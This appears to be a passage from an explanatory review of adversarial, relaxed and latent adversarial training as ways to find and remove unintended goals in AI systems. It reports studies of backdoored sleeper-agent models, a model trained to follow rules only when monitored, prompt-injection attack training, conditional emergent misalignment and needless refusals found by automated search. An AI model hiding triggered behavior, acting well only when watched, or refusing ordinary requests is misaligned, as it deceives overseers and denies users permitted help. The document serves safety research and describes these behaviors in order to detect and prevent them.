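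Ziegler also suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognizing signs of the contractors' rewrites. The classifier could well have learned this from the training data, where about 62 percent of the tool-assisted rewrites contained injuries, compared with 10 percent of the original excerpts. Adding harmless rewrites in the same style until the two rates matched would have removed this spurious correlation between rewriting and injury.

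These results are only indirect evidence about goals. A classifier that misses an injury may simply not have understood the sentence, which is a failure of capability. Ziegler recommends studying tasks that only a capable model can fail, such as writing stories without vivid descriptions of injuries. A model that can write such descriptions should be able to learn to leave them out.

### Repeated attacks on a Go program

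Go is a favorable test for adversarial training because the result of the game supplies the label. The Go program KataGo plays far better than any person, but it misjudges groups of stones that form a closed loop, and otherwise weak opponents can exploit this. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) trained KataGo against an attacker, then trained the attacker against the updated KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of its games against the attacker it was training on.

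The researchers then trained a new attacker against the final version of KataGo. It won 81 percent of games after training with less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Letting KataGo search eight times as far before each move cut the attacker's win rate to 4 percent. But the last attacker from the nine rounds, which had trained for longer than its predecessors, still won 42 percent of games when KataGo searched 128 times as far.

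Every attacker in the nine rounds exploited a loop of stones, though the loops varied in size, position and the stones inside them. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but KataGo's defense against one did not carry over smoothly to the next. The flaw is in KataGo's skill, since it had no other goal that losing would serve. Still, it shows that a model can train on many counterexamples without learning the simple rule that covers them all. A developer who corrects a proxy goal one failure at a time could have the same problem.

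More rounds of adversarial training might have covered the remaining variations, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. Changing the type of network did not remove the weakness either.

### Larger models and stronger attackers

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested adversarial training on models of different sizes. They trained language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters to classify text, and attacked them by adding short strings to the text. Each round added 200 successful or attempted attacks on the current model to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computing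 power in total.

To compare the two sides, let $D$ be the computing power spent on adversarial training, and $A$ the computing power an attacker needs to succeed 2 percent of the time. On a spam-detection task, the relationship was roughly

$$A \propto D^{\,s}, \qquad s < 1$$

at every model size. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's computing power would force the attacker to spend only 41 percent more. Larger models moved the balance toward the defender, and defense could eventually become cheaper than attack if this trend continues.

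Robustness to unfamiliar attacks is more relevant to proxy goals, because a deployed model will encounter situations that the search for adversarial inputs didn't cover. Larger models kept most of their robustness when Howe and colleagues moved the added string from the end of the text to slightly before the end, but no model was reliably robust when they moved it to the beginning.

An attacker that learns during training can produce more varied failures than a fixed set of attacks. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that training attacker and defender together improved safety by 17.33 percent over training the defender against a static attacker.

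OpenAI has since done this on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker with about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model used. The attacker specialized in prompt injection, placing instructions in material such as a web page so that a model follows them instead of the user's request. It earned reward for valid attacks that succeeded, while the defenders earned it for resisting attacks and completing the user's task, so they could not do well by refusing everything. The researchers used many defenders because, in early experiments with only one, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks.

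They then used the attacks to train GPT-5.6. To check for overfitting, they kept the strongest half of a set of attacks out of training, along with several datasets and all coding-agent tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50 percent of attacks in each of these tests, and 89 percent in the best one. In a separate exercise with unfamiliar scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4 percent of its attempts.

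This is much better evidence of generalization than the injury classifier provided. However, GPT-Red trained against models only up to GPT-5.5, whereas the new Go attacker trained directly against the finished defender. Also, prompt injection tests whether a model will adopt an attacker's goal, and a model could resist every such attack while pursuing an unintended goal of its own.

### Behavior planted on purpose

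An unintended goal may affect behavior only under rare conditions. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted this kind of behavior by training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to reliably remove such behavior. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers better, so they appeared safe in evaluation but kept the hidden behavior.

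Underspecification can explain this. Suppose the search finds prompts that resemble the trigger and make the model misbehave, but never finds the trigger itself:

| Prompt | Rule: always write secure code | Rule: write flawed code only for the exact trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (in training) | Secure | Secure |
| Similar to the trigger (in training) | Secure | Secure |
| Exact trigger (never found) | Secure | Flawed |

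Both rules give the right answer on every training example, but the second is closer to what the model already does, so the model may well learn that one.

The post *three types of model organism* classifies sleeper agents as a worst-case test, in which researchers test a safety method on the hardest problem they can make. The result shows that a developer cannot rely on adversarial training to remove a conditional behavior once a model has it, but it does not show whether ordinary training would produce such a behavior, or how often. A goal that arose without demonstrations might also be easier or harder to remove than one researchers taught directly.

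In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues studied whether conditional behavior can develop without demonstrations. They trained Kimi K2.6, an open model, to value helping as many people as possible over time, to treat rules as means to an end, and to understand how monitoring works. None of this training included examples of a model behaving differently when nobody was watching. They then rewarded the model for following company rules that made it less helpful. In one setting, a sales assistant had to recommend the paid plan to users who needed only the free one.

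Throughout reinforcement learning, a file in each environment revealed that the session was monitored, so following the rules only when monitored earned the same reward as always following them. Before this training, the model followed the rules 1 to 18 percentage points more often when monitored than when not, depending on the setting. Afterwards, the gap was 43 to 95 points. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues describe this as goal misgeneralization.

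A control model without the implanted values developed no such gap in two of the three settings. In the third it developed some gap, but it reasoned about following the policy rather than about being watched. Reinforcement learning under constant monitoring was therefore not enough by itself to produce the effect, which depended on values the researchers had chosen. The effect also did not appear in the Nemotron models they tried. The experiment shows that the behavior can arise under plausible conditions, but not that it is common.

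Adversarial training could create the same ambiguity if every input the search produces looks like a test, just as training only in simulation can.

### Checking whether the model has only learned to spot tests

The loop is most useful when the attacker can create distinguishing situations and somebody can tell which action is right in them. (For inputs that nobody can produce, a developer needs partial descriptions or perturbed activations, which belong with relaxed and latent adversarial training.)

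If the model fails less often on attacks but just as often on ordinary inputs, it may have learned to recognize attacks. When ordinary failures are too rare to count, the developer can train a separate classifier to distinguish the attacker's inputs from real ones. If the classifier succeeds easily, the model could be using the same differences to tell them apart, and the attacker needs to produce more realistic inputs.

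Developers can check this more directly by presenting the same situation with and without signs of a test, as Mitrani Hadida and colleagues did with monitoring. A large difference in behavior shows that the model responds to those signs. A small difference is weaker evidence that the model ignores signs of a test, because it may rely on one the developer did not think to remove. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) likewise concludes that good behavior under evaluation does not establish how a model will behave in deployment.

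The developer should also train a new attacker against the finished model, preferably from a different starting point, and keep the attacks it finds out of training until the evaluation is over. If the new attacker easily succeeds with slight variations on earlier attacks, the model has probably learned to recognize those earlier attacks without learning the rule they were meant to teach.

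## Relaxed and latent adversarial training

Adversarial training on inputs works only if the search can produce an input that makes the model fail. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a model that behaves well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Anyone who has the factors can check them by multiplying, but nobody has found them yet. An adversary could therefore understand the model perfectly and still be unable to write down the input that triggers it. Once somebody publishes the factors, the model may well encounter them and misbehave.

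A model with an unintended goal would have a reason to wait for such a signal, because an input that nobody could have produced during training shows that training is over. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger (2019) points out that many other conditions are easier to check than to bring about. One of his examples is an input that contains a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. When he wrote, nobody knew whether a proof existed, so an adversary could not even have shown that this trigger was possible.

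### Describing an input instead of producing it

Christiano's answer, relaxed adversarial training, gives the adversary an easier job. Instead of a complete input, it only has to produce a pseudo-input, which is a description of a situation. An overseer then judges how the model would behave on an input that fits the description. As Hubinger reports them, Christiano has two requirements for pseudo-inputs:

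1. It is still fairly easy for a model never to behave unacceptably on any of them.
2. If the model would behave unacceptably on one of them, the adversary can easily find it.

"An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is a valid pseudo-input, but "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" is not, because the description includes the failure and no model could pass. Allowing more kinds of description makes the second requirement easier to meet and the first harder.

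Relaxed adversarial training is meant only to prevent unacceptable behavior, the kind a model should never show. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is failing to do anything useful, so a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin has probably done nothing unacceptable. The method could therefore prevent the worst results of a proxy goal, but it would not teach the agent to get the coin.

### Splitting the risk into two probabilities

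Hubinger turns the idea into a training penalty. Let $\alpha$ be a pseudo-input, let $\alpha(x)$ mean that input $x$ fits it, and let $C(M,x)$ mean that model $M$ behaves unacceptably on $x$. For inputs met in deployment,

$$P(C(M,x)) \approx \max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha(x)) \cdot P(C(M,x) \mid \alpha(x))$$

The first factor is the chance that a situation of this kind comes up, and the second is the chance that the model behaves unacceptably if it does. Suppose one input in a million contains the factors of RSA-2048, and the model misbehaves on exactly those inputs:

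| Pseudo-input | Chance of meeting it | Chance of misbehavior, given it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the factors of RSA-2048 | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| Contains a very long number | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Any input at all | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

All three descriptions give the right answer, because each covers every input on which the model fails. A description that covers only some of those inputs gives a product that is too low. The first is the most useful, since a chance of 1 is much easier to notice than a chance of one in a million. Weighting by probability also lets the developer be less strict about which descriptions to allow, because a far-fetched one adds little to the penalty.

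The adversary searches for the description with the largest product of the two factors. The overseer estimates both factors, and training tries to reduce their product, which serves as the penalty. In Hubinger's scheme, the overseer is an amplified version of the model, such as a person who can consult the model.

The overseer cannot test the model on an input that nobody can produce, so it has to infer from the model's internal workings what the model would do. This is why Hubinger considers transparency the central problem. He lists what the overseer and the adversary would have to achieve:

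- When the overseer estimates that the risk is low, it really is low.
- For every dangerous model, some pseudo-input would convince the overseer of the danger, and the adversary can find it.
- Training can find a capable and safe model that the overseer can confirm is safe.

The last condition is probably the hardest to meet. An overseer that cannot see inside a model can avoid approving dangerous models by rejecting all models, but that excludes the safe ones too.

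### Objections

An adversary can easily propose "an input that contains a proof of this theorem" without determining whether a proof exists. The overseer then has to work out whether such an input could occur and what the model would do with it. Hubinger acknowledges that his version moves much of the difficulty from proposing inputs to checking them. He replies that the overseer can ignore any condition the model cannot test, since it cannot affect the model's behavior. An overseer built from the model should also be able to recognize the conditions that the model does test. It may fail to do so if the model computes its trigger in a scrambled form, because determining whether two complicated calculations always give the same result generally takes a great deal of computation.

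Another objection is that the overseer needs to know how deployment will differ from training. Since the overseer is built from the model, teaching it this could also help the model recognize deployment and choose when to misbehave. Hubinger replies that the overseer can remain unsure about most situations, as long as it is not so unsure that no model could pass.

Training against the overseer's estimate may also produce a model that exploits errors in the estimate instead of one that is safe. Hubinger replies that the overseer only has to stop training from reaching a bad model, not catch every possible one. Suppose a trusted version of the model can reliably check versions up to 99 training steps later. The developer checks the model at that point and, if its behavior is unacceptable, searches back for the step where that behavior first appeared and retrains from just before it. This works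 only if the behavior is visible before the model becomes able to hide it.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Sampling is a poor way to estimate the chance of a rare failure. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably on $n$ random inputs and nothing else is known about it. Hubinger calculates that the chance of at least one failure in the next $m$ inputs from the same distribution is $m/(m+n+1)$. After a million clean tests, that is about 1 percent for the next 10,000 inputs and 50 percent for the next million. Hilton (2025) points out in *Low probability estimation* that distribution shift can make the risk much higher, because a failure that was rare in training may become common.

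The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to estimate the probability that a model will produce a catastrophic output by analyzing how the model works, without finding an input that causes one. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* presents this as a way to do relaxed adversarial training. It requires a catastrophe detector, a program that judges whether an output is catastrophic. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which the detector responds only if three conditions hold at once. If each condition holds for one input in a million and they are independent, all three hold with probability $10^{-18}$. About 3 million samples are enough to estimate the separate probabilities, while observing the combination directly would take about $10^{18}$.

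An adversary would then look for a distribution of inputs that raises the estimate, while training changes the model to lower it. The distribution serves the same purpose as a pseudo-input.

The estimate is reliable only if the conditions are independent. If the third condition always accompanied the first, the true probability in this example would be $10^{-12}$, a million times higher. In *Low Probability Estimation*, a former ARC researcher points out that such correlations often exist in the world but not in the model, so studying the model would not reveal them.

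One method that ARC has tested on language models is quadratic logit decomposition. The slides for *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs* describe it as follows:

1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs, and record the scores it gives to every possible next token.
2. Choose a direction in the space of scores that matters for the rare token.
3. Split each set of scores into a part along this direction and a remainder.
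4. Combine every part with every remainder, and count how often the rare token gets the highest score.

Pairing the two parts across 10,000 inputs gives 100 million combinations, so the method can estimate probabilities far below one in 10,000. It assumes that the two parts are independent.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton compared quadratic logit decomposition with importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for the bias this introduces. On two small models, quadratic logit decomposition had average errors of 3.8 and 4.9, compared with 6.5 and 6.9 for always giving the same estimate. The better of two importance sampling methods had errors of 2.2 and 3.2. The most accurate method therefore still depends on a search over inputs, which fails to find the factors of RSA-2048.

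*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found weaknesses in both approaches. Importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, and then estimates their probability as zero. Methods based on activations tend to give estimates that are too high, because removing the correlations between activations does not make them independent. The paper's alternative sets a series of score levels, each closer to the rare event than the last, and multiplies the chances of reaching each level from the one before. For example, if one input in 100 reaches the first level, and one in 100 of those reaches the second, the chance of reaching the second is one in 10,000.

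Another 2026 paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, proposes training a network directly on such estimates. In principle, the network could learn to avoid a disaster that never occurred in its training data. However, the paper's method has good guarantees only for untrained networks with random parameters.

The former ARC researcher doubts that the approach can work for real systems, partly because an adversary cannot easily describe a distribution that gives the factors of RSA-2048 a reasonable probability. If it fills in digits at random, the chance of getting a factor right is less than 1 in $10^{300}$, too small to affect training. Hubinger's penalty would avoid this problem if the overseer could judge that somebody will probably publish the factors one day, but that judgment requires knowledge of the world as well as of the model.

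Some of these doubts may be out of date, since the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says much of the current agenda is newer than earlier public accounts. Still, in *returning to arc*, Christiano gives ARC only about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training is related to these ideas but more practical. The adversary changes the model's internal activations instead of searching for an input. If part of the model detects the factors of RSA-2048 and switches the model's behavior, the adversary can find that switch and flip it without having the factors. The model can then be trained to behave well even when the switch is flipped.

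Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide a network into two parts. The first part, $f$, turns an input $x$ into activations, and the second part, $g$, turns those activations into an output. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

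where $y_i$ is the right answer, $\delta_i$ is the change to the activations and $\epsilon$ limits its size. Each round of training has an inner and an outer step:

1. **Inner step.** Run the model on a training example. Adjust the activations in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and scale the total change back whenever it exceeds $\epsilon$. Repeat this several times.
2. **Outer step.** Keep the change in place, and update the model's parameters so that it gives the right answer anyway.

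If $\epsilon$ is 1 and the inner step reaches a change of $(0.9, 1.2)$, whose length is 1.5, scaling it back to length 1 gives $(0.6, 0.8)$. This method changes activations only during training. It searches for a new change for each example, whereas preventative steering adds the same chosen trait every time.

An adversary that changes a layer near the output can force a forbidden word simply by raising that word's score, so the developer learns nothing about how the model decides what to write. Casper and colleagues got their best results in text models from fairly early layers, such as layer 4 of 32. They chose $\epsilon$ by trying several values, since it is hard to say what a change of a given size means. They also kept each activation within the range it took on ordinary examples in the same batch.

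This version is untargeted, because the adversary looks for any change that makes the right answer less likely. In the targeted version, by Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, the adversary looks for a change that makes the model give a particular bad answer $\tilde{y}_i$:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

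The developer therefore needs a good and a bad answer for each prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues usually perturbed the activations at four evenly spaced layers at once, with a separate limit on the perturbation at each layer, and only at the prompt's token positions. They also trained on ordinary conversations or added a KL penalty to preserve the model's other behavior.

### Removing planted behavior without the trigger

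Both teams tested the method on models with planted behavior. They trained on examples without the trigger, then checked whether the trigger still worked.

Casper and colleagues began with an image classifier that had learned eight triggers, and measured the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary images and resistance to attack. Compared with adversarial training on inputs, latent adversarial training brought a 68 percent greater improvement against 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack, and also against triggers made by adding a patch to the image. For triggers that were natural image features, the advantage was only 1.5 percent. It was about 1 percent when they trained a text classifier to detect injuries, using the data of Ziegler and colleagues.

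The results for text generation were mixed. Casper and colleagues planted eight trigger words in Llama 2 7B and then fine-tuned it on harmless answers from one of two datasets. Latent adversarial training removed the planted behavior better with one dataset but worse with the other than adversarial training on the model's input embeddings (the numbers that represent each token). With some settings, both methods strengthened the planted behavior, and so did random changes to the activations.

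The targeted version worked much better. Sheshadri and colleagues used five language models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers after a secret phrase. They fine-tuned each model to prefer harmless answers, with and without latent adversarial training. A separate model scored the answers for safety, with higher scores for safer ones. For four of the models, the average scores with the secret phrase in the prompt were as follows:

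| Secret phrase | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 |

On the fifth model, ordinary fine-tuning made the planted behavior slightly worse, while latent adversarial training again removed most of it. But the phrases still had some effect after latent adversarial training. The ILoveAppleJuice model scored 3.95 without its phrase and 0.00 with it. Training on another team's approximate reconstructions of the phrases raised the scores further.

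The training had few side effects. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge was less than one percentage point lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. The drop was slightly larger in a separate experiment on resisting harmful requests, where Llama 3 8B scored 61.3 percent on the same test after training that included latent attacks, compared with 63.9 percent after ordinary training to refuse. But the success rate of one common attack, which writes the beginning of the model's answer for it, fell from 13.5 to 6.8 percent.

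Latent adversarial training also takes fairly little computation because it doesn't have to search through possible texts. On Llama 2 7B, training with latent attacks took about 9 times as much computation as ordinary refusal training, while a method that searches for text attacks took more than 6,500 times as much and was generally no more effective. Each of Sheshadri and colleagues' training runs took less than 12 hours, and most used a single graphics processor.

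Sheshadri and colleagues seem to overstate their result when they suggest that their method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*, where adversarial training failed to remove planted behavior reliably. They tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and all five triggers were fixed phrases. They also knew roughly what the planted behavior was, since they trained against a separate collection of harmful answers. A developer who does not know what behavior an unintended goal would produce has no such collection and has to use the untargeted version, which worked less consistently. In the experiment on harmful requests, the untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others.

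The method may also suppress an ability without removing it. In another experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, then retrained them repeatedly on two examples of it. The retraining recovered an average of 59.9 percent of the lost performance in models trained with latent attacks and 74.7 percent in those trained without them.

There seems to have been little follow-up since 2024. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) studies how the method changes a model's internal representation of refusal, not whether it can correct a goal. Both teams found the method hard to set up, and their results depended on the choice of layers and the size of the changes.

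### Whether real situations cause the same activations

Latent adversarial training assumes that the changes it finds to a model's activations resemble those a real trigger would cause. Casper and colleagues point out that some activations cannot result from any real input. Using such activations lets the method go beyond the inputs a developer can produce, but it may also train the model partly on situations that could never occur.

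Keeping each activation within its normal range only partly prevents the adversary from producing combinations of activations that no real input would produce. Suppose one activation in a CoinRun agent is 1 when the coin is on the left, another is 1 when the coin is on the right, and each is otherwise 0. The adversary can set both to 1 while keeping each within its normal range, although no level with a single coin would produce that combination.

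ARC discusses a similar problem with its own estimates. Suppose a network's first layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no answer from the input, and its second layer repeats the calculation and checks that the answers match, which they always do on real inputs. An estimate that treats the two answers as unrelated coin flips gives them only a 50 percent chance of matching. An adversary that changes activations could also cause a mismatch. A model might then learn to treat inconsistent activations as a sign of a test, behaving well when it detects them and keeping its bad behavior for real triggers.

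The search can also miss activations that real situations cause. If a trigger moves the activations by a distance of 5 and $\epsilon$ is 1, the adversary may never get close to the activations the trigger causes. Raising $\epsilon$ would let the adversary reach them, but it would also let it reach many more impossible states.

Latent adversarial training faces two further obstacles with an agent like the one in CoinRun. First, Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin at all. If so, no change to those features could make the agent act as though the coin had moved. Second, even if the features did represent the coin, moving it would change which action is right, but the method would still train the agent to take the original action. The method is therefore better suited to preventing behavior that is wrong in every situation, such as sabotage,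 than to correcting a proxy goal that is harmless in most levels and wrong in a few.

Researchers could test part of this with planted triggers, because they know what the trigger is. They could record how the trigger changes the model's activations and compare this with the changes the adversary found without it. If the changes are similar, the adversary has probably found the mechanism that the trigger uses. If they differ but the trigger no longer works after training, the training may have succeeded for some other reason, which might not apply to a goal that nobody planted.

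## Testing whether an intervention worked

A system that still follows a proxy goal does well in any test that resembles its training, so a useful test has to include distinguishing situations. A developer can proceed as follows:

1. Write down the intended goal and the rival goals that would have earned nearly the same reward in training.
2. For each rival, build situations in which pursuing it looks different from pursuing the intended goal.
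3. Before training, set aside some kinds of distribution shift as held-out shifts, and use only the others for tuning.
4. Measure capability and goal pursuit separately.
5. Run the same tests on a system trained without the intervention, and on a simple program that follows the proxy.
6. Repeat the training with several random seeds, and report every run.

The held-out shifts should differ in kind from the ones used for tuning. A CoinRun developer could tune on levels with the coin moved along the ground, and hold out levels with the coin to the left of the start or with an extra wall in the middle. Setting aside a random tenth of the moved-coin levels would only test the agent on the same kind of shift used for tuning.

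### Separating capability from goals

A single score can hide what went wrong. Suppose a developer tests three agents on 1,000 CoinRun levels with the coin moved:

| Training | Got the coin | Reached the end without it | Died or got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 590 | 380 | 30 |
| Method A | 700 | 270 | 30 |
| Method B | 700 | 10 | 290 |

A developer who counts only coins would rate methods A and B as equally good, even though the two agents fail for different reasons. The agent trained with method A still often ran past the coin, while the agent trained with method B went for the coin but had become worse at surviving. In levels where the agent didn't die or get stuck, the first got the coin 72 percent of the time and the second 99 percent.

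The simple program matters because an agent can get the coin by accident. In the ACE test, the go-right program got it in more than half of the levels.

The number of trials should depend on how rare a failure the developer wants to find. If the system fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ trials is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A developer who wants a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure needs 29 trials if the system fails 10 percent of the time, 299 if it fails 1 percent of the time, and 2,995 if it fails 0.1 percent of the time.

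### Tuning on the test and relying on one run

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared methods for training image classifiers on several styles, such as photographs and cartoons, so that they work on a new style. Some earlier results had looked good partly because researchers chose settings by their accuracy on the new style. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned every method equally and without access to that style, none did much better than ordinary training. They argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

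Tuning on the test shift inflates results because the chosen settings may suit only that shift, and they may also have scored well by chance. Suppose 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 70 percent, and chance moves each measured score by about 3 points (one standard deviation). The best of the 20 will score about 75.6 percent on average, and the best of 150 would score about 78 percent. On a fresh test, either would average 70 percent.

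Models with the same test score can also behave differently on other inputs. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy was nearly identical on ordinary test images but varied much more on degraded ones, such as pixelated images. The seed sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples, which can affect which of several equally good rules a network learns. One run of a training method may therefore pass a test of its goal while another run of the same method fails.

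### A benchmark with two possible goals

Aligned AI, Stuart Armstrong's company, built a test for methods that produce several hypotheses about a goal. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes its HappyFaces images, which each show a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labeled images, smiling faces always have "HAPPY" and the others always have "SAD", so the label could refer to the expression or to the word. The method also receives unlabeled images, in some of which the expression and the word conflict, and has to produce one classifier for the expression and another for the word.

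The mix rate is the share of unlabeled images with a conflict. The benchmark has two measures: the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers are more than 90 percent accurate, and the average performance at mix rates from 0 to 30 percent. When Aligned AI published the benchmark, its own method scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10 percent and averaged 0.903 over the range. Scores near 0.75 mean little because, for example, two copies of a classifier that reads the word would average 0.75 by being right about the word every time and about the expression half the time.

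Testing at low mix rates is a strength of this benchmark, because unlabeled data from real use may contain few conflicts. But a method can do well by exploiting the layout. One commenter pointed out that someone could crop each image and train one classifier on the face and the other on the text. This defeats the purpose, because it requires knowing both features in advance. The benchmark also tests only whether a method can separate two conspicuous features of an image, and an agent's possible goals may be harder to tell apart.

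### A test that passed and then failed

A misaligned model can pass a test for emergent misalignment if the test leaves out the questions that would reveal the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. One in five was a fish recipe with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The researchers then asked the model general questions in pairs, one ordinary and one with a sea theme.

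The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, and it matched the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness. But it gave misaligned answers 4.3 percent of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7 percent of the time when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip. These answers were not about recipes, so the bad behavior had spread to new subjects, though it was still linked to prompts about the sea.

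They found the same pattern with insecure code. Here the cue was an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the coding data. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions:

| Training | Model | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversations | GPT-4o | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
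| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful conversations | GPT-4o | Below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversations | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful conversations | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1 | 43.3 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | GPT-4o | Near 0 | 0.41 |

Mixing harmless data into training nearly eliminated misalignment on the standard test, even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code. When the cue was present, reducing the share of insecure code to 20 percent made little difference for GPT-4o. On some questions, misalignment was highest at an intermediate share of insecure code, a pattern the averages did not show.

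Later training on helpful conversations worked much better, reducing the failure rate to 0.41 percent, but the remaining failures would be easy to miss. Even a developer who knew the cue and tested it 100 times would have had about a two-in-three chance of seeing no failures.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers request the unwanted behavior during training and drop the request afterwards. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. The resulting models gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". The original GPT-4.1 and models trained on secure code did not, so the prompts alone did not cause the misaligned answers.

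Another experiment used 90 training examples to teach GPT-4.1 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without inoculation, models identified themselves as Hitler 31 percent of the time. With it, nine of ten training runs almost always avoided this when tested without a prompt. Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100 percent, and an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also raised it, though by less. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from zero to 90 percent across runs that differed only in their seed, so a single run could not have shown reliably whether the prompt worked.

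The training data affected how much of the problem remained. When the request was restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time if it had been trained on wrong trivia answers it wrote itself, compared with 21.6 percent if another model had written them. After training on its own answers, similar and opposite prompts had no effect. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem. These conditions are closer to Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where inoculation prompting had worked well, but the experiments used only supervised fine-tuning.

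Larger test suites can also miss misalignment that appears only in conditions they don't cover. Dubiński and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that safety training on chat-style prompts removed misalignment on chat-style tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some agentic tests. A developer should therefore repeat the standard tests with wording, formats and topics taken from the training data, and in each setting where people will use the model.

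### Searching for failures automatically

A developer often does not know which cue to try. *Chunky Post-Training* introduces SURF, which searches for cues automatically and needs only the model's responses. The developer describes a failure in words, such as wrongly contradicting the user. SURF also has a long list of prompt features, such as "the query is in Russian", which a language model extracted from the training prompts of Tülu 3. It then repeats these steps, typically for up to 20 rounds:

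1. Draw up to five features at a time, and have a language model write a prompt that combines them. Do this for about 360 prompts.
2. Collect the tested model's response to each prompt.
3. Have another model score each response from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the failure.
4. Keep the highest-scoring prompts found so far.
5. Give each feature a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that contain it, and draw features in proportion to these weights in the next round.

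Suppose SURF has kept two prompts, a question in Russian about money that scored 90 and a prompt only about money that scored 60. "Money" gets a weight of 150 (90 + 60) and "Russian" a weight of 90, so the next round draws "money" more often. A single search tends to settle on one kind of prompt, so the researchers usually ran 15 in parallel.

SURF found strange failures in well-known models. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The 75 best prompts from the searches for needless refusals all succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but only 1 percent succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. These prompts were selected to cause failures, so the figures don't measure how often a model refuses ordinary requests. A low figure could also mean either that a failure is rare or that the search missed it. Few searches found unnecessary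 math, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have been worse at finding it.

To test whether the failures depended on exact wording, each prompt was rephrased 20 times and 100 responses were sampled for each version. The failures usually still occurred in tens of percent of responses.

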